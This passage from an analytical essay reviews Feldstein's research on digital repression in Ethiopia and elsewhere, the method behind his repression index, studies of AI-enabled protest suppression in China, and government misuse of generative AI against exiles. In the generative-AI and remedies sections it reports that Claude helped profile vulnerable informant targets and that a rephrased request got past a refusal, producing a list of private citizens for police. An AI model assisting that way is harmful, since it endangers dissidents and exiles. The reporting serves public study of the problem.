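Ethiopia's government used blunter methods. It often cut off the internet, filtered websites, spied on journalists and opposition politicians, and prosecuted people for what they shared online. During protests, opposition groups got round the shutdowns by spreading news of government abuses through physical networks. Feldstein told E-International Relations that these groups eventually forced a change of leadership. Prime Minister Hailemariam Desalegn resigned in February 2018, and Abiy Ahmed replaced him that April.

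The shutdowns did not keep Hailemariam in power. It is harder to say how much the opposition's workaround contributed to his fall, because the protests had gone on for years and the ruling coalition was divided. The protesters got a new leader, Abiy, but he came from the same coalition, which stayed in power.

The new prime minister brought improvements at first. Feldstein's chapter summary describes digital repression in 2020 as very different from earlier years, though many of the changes were still at an early stage. But when Feldstein testified to a US congressional commission in May 2020, an internet shutdown in the Oromia region was continuing despite the spread of Covid, although access had reportedly returned in some areas. In November 2020 war broke out between the federal government and the leaders of Tigray, in the north, and most of that region had no internet until after a peace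 agreement two years later. Fighting in the Amhara region in 2023 led the government to cut mobile internet there too.

Chinese companies built much of the network that the government was switching off. ZTE was the main builder of Ethiopia's national telecom system, and its chief executive boasted in 2009 that no other country had left its whole network to one equipment supplier. Pereira (2025) puts Chinese loans for Ethiopian fibre-optic networks, data centres and public surveillance at more than $3.1 billion. This figure needs some care because it does not separate surveillance from ordinary infrastructure, and Pereira wrongly describes Huawei as state-owned.

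In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Feldstein (2020) nevertheless thought it would be inaccurate to hold China responsible for Ethiopia's repression. In Addis Ababa he had met Tekleberhan Woldearegay, a former director of the Information Network Security Agency, which carries out most of the repression. Tekleberhan dismissed the idea that the agency worked secretly with the Chinese as "a completely false perception" and said it had bought technology from Israel, Italy, Germany, the United States and China. He had good reason to play down foreign influence, but Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had independently found Israeli, Italian and German spyware in use against Ethiopian dissidents and journalists, some of them in the United States.

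However, the Western and Israeli spyware let the agency break into chosen people's devices, while the Chinese-built network carried everyone's traffic. Feldstein acknowledged that China's role had let it "shape the government's choices" and had supplied capabilities for surveillance and censorship. His verdict on responsibility understates that role. For shutdowns, though, who owned the network probably mattered more than who built it, because a government with a state telecom monopoly can order the company to turn off the service.

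Ethiopia does not appear in the 2019 surveillance index. It is also missing from the African list in Feldstein's 2020 testimony, which added social media monitoring to the technologies covered. The published summary of the 2022 update gives only totals, so it does not show whether Ethiopia was added. Ethiopia is not in the table of swing states either, probably because its electoral democracy score was below the cut-off, which Feldstein set at Serbia's level.

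The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, did list Ethiopia among 12 African countries with Huawei safe cities, according to China-Global South Project's *Huawei's Surveillance Technology Program "Safe Cities" Now Active in 12 African Countries*. Feldstein's own list shrank from 15 African countries in September 2019 to 13 in May 2020, losing Nigeria and Rwanda. So Ethiopia's absence from his list may reflect thin sources as much as a lack of cameras.

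A country with an appalling record of digital repression could be missing from an index of AI surveillance because it did not need AI to repress people. In his testimony, Feldstein called safe cities "boutique surveillance techniques" and said that repression in Africa still depended mostly on people. Shutdowns and arrests take little technical skill, and the surveillance that did occur mostly targeted individuals.

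### How Feldstein chose the cases

The best evidence that repression has domestic causes is how it changed over time in Ethiopia. China had helped build the network before 2018, and it was still in place when Abiy relaxed controls and when the government tightened them again. The change of leader and the wars can therefore explain why repression fell and then rose, but Chinese equipment cannot. The equipment may still have made repression easier or cheaper throughout. The Philippines allows a similar but rougher comparison, since manipulation continued there after the Chinese camera project collapsed.

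The comparison between countries is much weaker. Feldstein told The Page 99 Test that he was nervous about the Thai trip and planned a visit to the Philippines as a back-up. Both trips went well, so he included both countries. He chose Ethiopia because its government's use of digital tools had already attracted a lot of attention. It is reasonable to go where people will talk, and senior policymakers and intelligence officials in Bangkok discussed sensitive matters with him at length. But all three governments used digital repression heavily, so the cases cannot show what distinguishes them from governments that use it less. He would also have needed a country with similar politics and much less digital repression.

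All three governments also had a choice of suppliers. Thailand and the Philippines are US treaty allies, and Ethiopia shopped in at least five countries. China was always likely to look less important in such places. Feldstein's own testimony points to a harder case in Zimbabwe, where American sanctions made Western companies wary and Chinese firms supplied tools that the government would have struggled to get elsewhere. A chapter on Zimbabwe might well have given China a larger part. (Feldstein calls domestic causes "push" factors and Chinese supply a "pull", the reverse of how Greitens uses the words, so readers should take care when comparing the two.)

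Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia were also all politically volatile, which makes the influence of domestic politics easier to see. Researchers can compare conditions before and after a coup, the election of a populist president or a mass protest movement. In a stable autocracy such as Vietnam, where the same party stays in power for decades, control can build up without any crisis to reveal its causes. Domestic politics may matter just as much there, but evidence from these three countries can't establish that. Stable autocracies are also less likely to let their intelligence officers speak to a visiting American scholar.

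We can learn even less from the cases about established democracies. The Philippines had a Congress that could refuse money for cameras, but its president was openly trying to silence critics, and V-Dem classed the country as an electoral autocracy by 2021. Feldstein thinks the governments of Botswana, Ghana and Mauritius bought Chinese surveillance technology mostly for ordinary law enforcement. The danger there is that police will misuse it, or that a later government will inherit it. To study that danger, he would have had to look at courts, police rules and data protection in countries where the ruler's survival is not at stake.

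## Whether AI has strengthened repression since 2021

Feldstein built the repression index to show whether digital repression is growing worldwide, which case studies of three countries cannot do. He has kept updating it since the book came out, and in September 2026 he and Shreya Joshi used it to argue that repression has increased since 2021 and that AI is a big part of the reason.

### How the index works

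The raw material comes from the Digital Society Project, a survey in which specialists, usually at least five per country, answer questions about the politics of the internet there. Feldstein (2025), in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, combines eight of the ratings into one score:

- how often the government blocks political content on websites
- how often it shuts down the internet
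- how often it shuts down social media platforms
- how much political content it removes from social media
- how much political content on social media it monitors
- how often it spreads false or misleading information to its own population
- how often major political parties do the same
- arrests for political content online

The score comes from factor analysis, which assumes that the ratings move together because they all reflect one thing that nobody can observe directly:

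$$x_{ik} = \lambda_k D_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here *x* is country *i*'s rating on variable *k*, *D* is the country's underlying level of digital repression, λ is how closely the variable tracks *D*, and ε is the part of the rating that *D* doesn't explain. The method estimates the λs from the correlations between the eight ratings, then finds the most likely *D* for each country. Variables that correlate more strongly with the others get more weight, so the index can underrate a government that relies on one unusual method.

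Feldstein builds the capacity score in the same way from four other ratings: the government's ability to block websites, shut down the internet, regulate online content and defend itself against cyberattacks. The last fits poorly, because protecting government networks does not help silence critics.

These scores are the basis for the book's finding that autocracies repress online far more than liberal democracies do. Regime type predicted little in the surveillance index, but the two results are compatible because a democracy can buy the same cameras and use them less against its critics. Part of the link between autocracy and online repression follows from V-Dem's definitions, however, because they require a democracy to have free expression, which a government restricts when it blocks critical websites.

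### A small rise since 2021

Feldstein and Joshi report that the average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar became more repressive. So did some countries with historically low scores, including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

They call the numbers "grim", but the average rose by only 0.04, which is very little for factor scores, whose standard deviation is usually about one. Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Digital Society Survey Codebook* that country ratings can shift slightly between releases, partly because experts join and leave the survey. If each country's score were off by 0.3 in a random direction, most of the error would cancel out across 180 countries, but the difference between two yearly averages would still have a standard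 error of about 0.03, nearly as large as the reported rise. The true error could be smaller if the same experts make the same mistakes every year, or larger if experts everywhere have become more pessimistic.

The count of countries adds little evidence. If Feldstein and Joshi compared each country with the average for the same year, the threshold itself rose, and the count depends on how unevenly repression is distributed as well as on how much of it there is.

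These figures may also differ from older ones because of a change in method. Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (2022) took account of how many people used social media in calculating five of the eight variables, but the description of the newer release mentions no such adjustment. The newer file covers 2005 to 2024 in one series, so it is a much safer basis for a trend than two separate releases.

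### What could explain the rise

None of the eight variables measures the use of AI. The monitoring question comes closest, because software lets a government read more posts, but an expert would give the same rating to a government that used thousands of extra clerks to read them. The survey also covers only the internet and social media, so a government could put facial recognition cameras on every street without changing its score. Although the index has risen, it can't show whether AI is strengthening repression.

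Causes other than AI are also plausible. Russia tightened censorship after invading Ukraine in 2022, and Myanmar's army has been fighting a civil war since its coup in 2021. The United States, Argentina and Italy all changed governments between 2021 and 2025. An explanation based on Feldstein's own theory, which puts domestic politics first, would begin with events like these. The spread of social media also gives governments more to monitor and more reason to do it.

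The index could still provide a rough test. If AI were driving the rise, scores for monitoring should have increased more than scores for shutdowns, which need no AI, and monitoring scores should have increased most in countries that had recently acquired the technology. Feldstein and Joshi's overall averages do not separate monitoring from shutdowns, or recent adopters from other countries.

Feldstein and Joshi's argument about AI therefore depends on its scale, speed and efficiency, and on the falling cost of running advanced models, which lets weaker states use them. They call the result the "democratization" of repression. This is a real change from the book, in which a shortage of trained analysts held such states back. That shortage matters much less if a model can interpret the data.

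### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can suppress dissent comes from China and covers the years before 2021. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial recognition, identified by searching nearly three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

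Measuring the effect of those purchases is harder. Police buy more AI where there has been trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused unrest. The economists got round this by using the weather. They had an algorithm search 18 weather variables for conditions that predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they asked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in places where the police already had more AI:

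$$\text{unrest}_{it} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 (W_{it} \times A_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls}$$

When a prefecture had an average stock of police AI at the end of the previous quarter, weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest is associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With one standard deviation more AI, the figure is 0.69, a quarter lower. In a separate estimate for AI and high-resolution cameras bought together, the effect of weather falls by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras without AI did not change the effect.

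AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought did not have this effect, which makes it less likely that the effect arose only because well-run or technologically advanced prefectures were calmer anyway. The evidence also supports Feldstein's claim that AI saves labour. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

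The study shows that AI dampened surges in unrest, but is much less clear about whether it reduced unrest overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI goes with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. The main estimate is also only just distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". China also has an unusually capable police force, so the result may not apply to a country like Uganda.

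*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) provides evidence on other autocracies, using the same expert survey as Feldstein. It found that digital repression is associated with a lower risk of protest and with more torture and imprisonment, so dictators seem to use digital methods alongside violence rather than in place of it. The link to how long a regime survives was small and statistically insignificant. The paper's measure, like Feldstein's, covers digital repression in general, so it cannot isolate AI.

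### The cost of errors

Frantz and colleagues expected digital surveillance to spare autocrats the "collateral damage" of older methods, because it could pick out real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) disagree in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, because any program that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. The state punishes many harmless people and risks a backlash if the threshold is low, but misses real opponents if it is high.

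False alarms are the biggest problem when real opponents are rare. In a city of ten million people with 1,000 protest organisers, software that spots 90 percent of the organisers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. If the police raised the threshold until only one innocent person in 10,000 was flagged, false alarms would fall to about 1,000, but the software might find only 300 organisers.

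Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats, while local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them. They expect governments to swing between tightening control and suddenly loosening it, and cite the end of China's "zero covid" policy in 2022 as an example. That example is weak, because the protesters were angry about years of lockdowns, which would have been unpopular however well the software worked.

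Their general point is sound, but they overstate how much it limits AI. A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once, even if it never eliminates them. Many autocrats also tolerate false alarms, and some may welcome them, because arbitrary punishment frightens everyone.

Expensive surveillance systems can disappoint, as Lahore's cameras did. But a system that is bad at preventing burglary may still be adequate for identifying people at a rally.

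### Generative AI and exiles

Since 2021 governments have also gained access to chatbots and other generative AI, which can write, translate and program. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how governments use these tools against critics abroad. It describes surveillance operations that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found and stopped between January and July 2026.

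In one of them, an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to look for people who were short of money or separated from their families. Claude also noted which of them had relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. It then drafted messages in Syrian dialect for the operator, who did not speak Arabic, and translated the replies as they came in. Claude refused several other requests, including one for covert interrogation.

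A Chinese state security bureau asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong practitioners. Anthropic writes that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. However, Anthropic gives no earlier staff numbers.

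Mali's case best fits Feldstein and Joshi's argument about weaker states, although it did not concern exiles. One consultant to the security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks. A few years earlier, designing one would probably have taken a team of engineers or a foreign supplier.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios, in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Feldstein has argued something close to this all along. But cheaper surveillance can still extend to private citizens whom nobody would previously have paid an analyst to study.

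OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers an earlier case, involving what a user linked to Chinese law enforcement called "cyber special operations". According to CyberScoop, the user regularly had ChatGPT edit reports on these operations, which revealed a worldwide campaign to harass and silence China's critics. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo described such operations as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". So China was still devoting a lot of resources to this work, and ChatGPT's documented role in the reports was editing them.

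These sources are also one-sided. AI companies see only their own customers, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, so the sources can't show how common such misuse is. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), three researchers connected with Citizen Lab, analysed the Anthropic cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. According to a summary on anoni.net, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they note that nothing in the cases shows the reconnaissance leading to a physical attack. There is good evidence that AI has made spying on exiles easier, but nobody has yet measured how many more people have been silenced.

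### Feldstein's remedies

The book's remedies follow from the dictator's digital dilemma. If rulers weigh the consequences repression could have for them, others can try to make those consequences worse. Feldstein proposes making repression more damaging to a government's reputation, pressuring platforms and imposing sanctions, and he wants activists to keep adapting their methods.

Damage to reputation matters most to governments that need foreign investors, such as Thailand's. Feldstein admits that large autocracies are hard to influence, and foreign disapproval harms China relatively little.

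A review in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* objected that the book offers little for dealing with Chinese firms. This is a serious gap, given their lead in the surveillance index. American campaigners can embarrass Facebook or lobby Congress to regulate it, but they can't put similar pressure on Huawei. Sanctions can help Chinese suppliers, as they did in Zimbabwe. Feldstein could reply that demand matters more than supply, so campaigners should focus on the buyers. The Philippine Congress delayed Safe Philippines, but few autocracies have a legislature that can do that.

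Pressure on platforms now has to include AI companies. Pundyk and colleagues want these companies to disclose cases of repression across borders, warn the targeted communities and preserve evidence. They also suggest that companies look for suspicious combinations of tasks, such as monitoring social media, locating people and inferring their politics, instead of relying on keywords. Better detection would help. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused to produce a report on "stability maintenance" but, after the user rephrased the request, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control.

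Even a company that catches every abuser can only close their accounts. Klein told Axios that some abusers had moved to open-source models, which they can run themselves, and Mali's government ended up running its system locally on other models. Pressure on AI companies can therefore slow governments down and expose what they are doing, but it probably won't stop a determined government.

### Hungary, Nepal and Bangladesh

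Activists have had some successes. Feldstein and Joshi point to Hungary, where exposing corruption and opening channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters using smartphones and social media forced their leaders from office.

These three cases show that digital repression can fail, but they are weak evidence that AI helps the opposition. The tools that Feldstein and Joshi credit are media channels, phones and social media, which activists already had in 2011. Nepal's government banned most major social media platforms days before the protests, and Bangladesh's cut off the internet during the 2024 uprising. Both measures angered people whom the governments needed to keep at home, which is the backlash that the dictator's digital dilemma would predict. Hungary differs because it still held elections that the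 opposition could win.

AI may well become more useful to activists. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2026, argues that activists are learning to use it to compete with governments on more equal terms. Falling costs help small campaign groups as well as weak states, but a campaign group has no police force and cannot demand records from a phone company.

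Some opponents of governments also use AI to spread falsehoods. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found one person using 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false news in support of the Awami League, which the 2024 uprising had removed from power. The person used AI to write at least 1,500 headlines, and the targets included the student protest leaders. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved, and no evidence that the stories spread beyond the channels that posted them.
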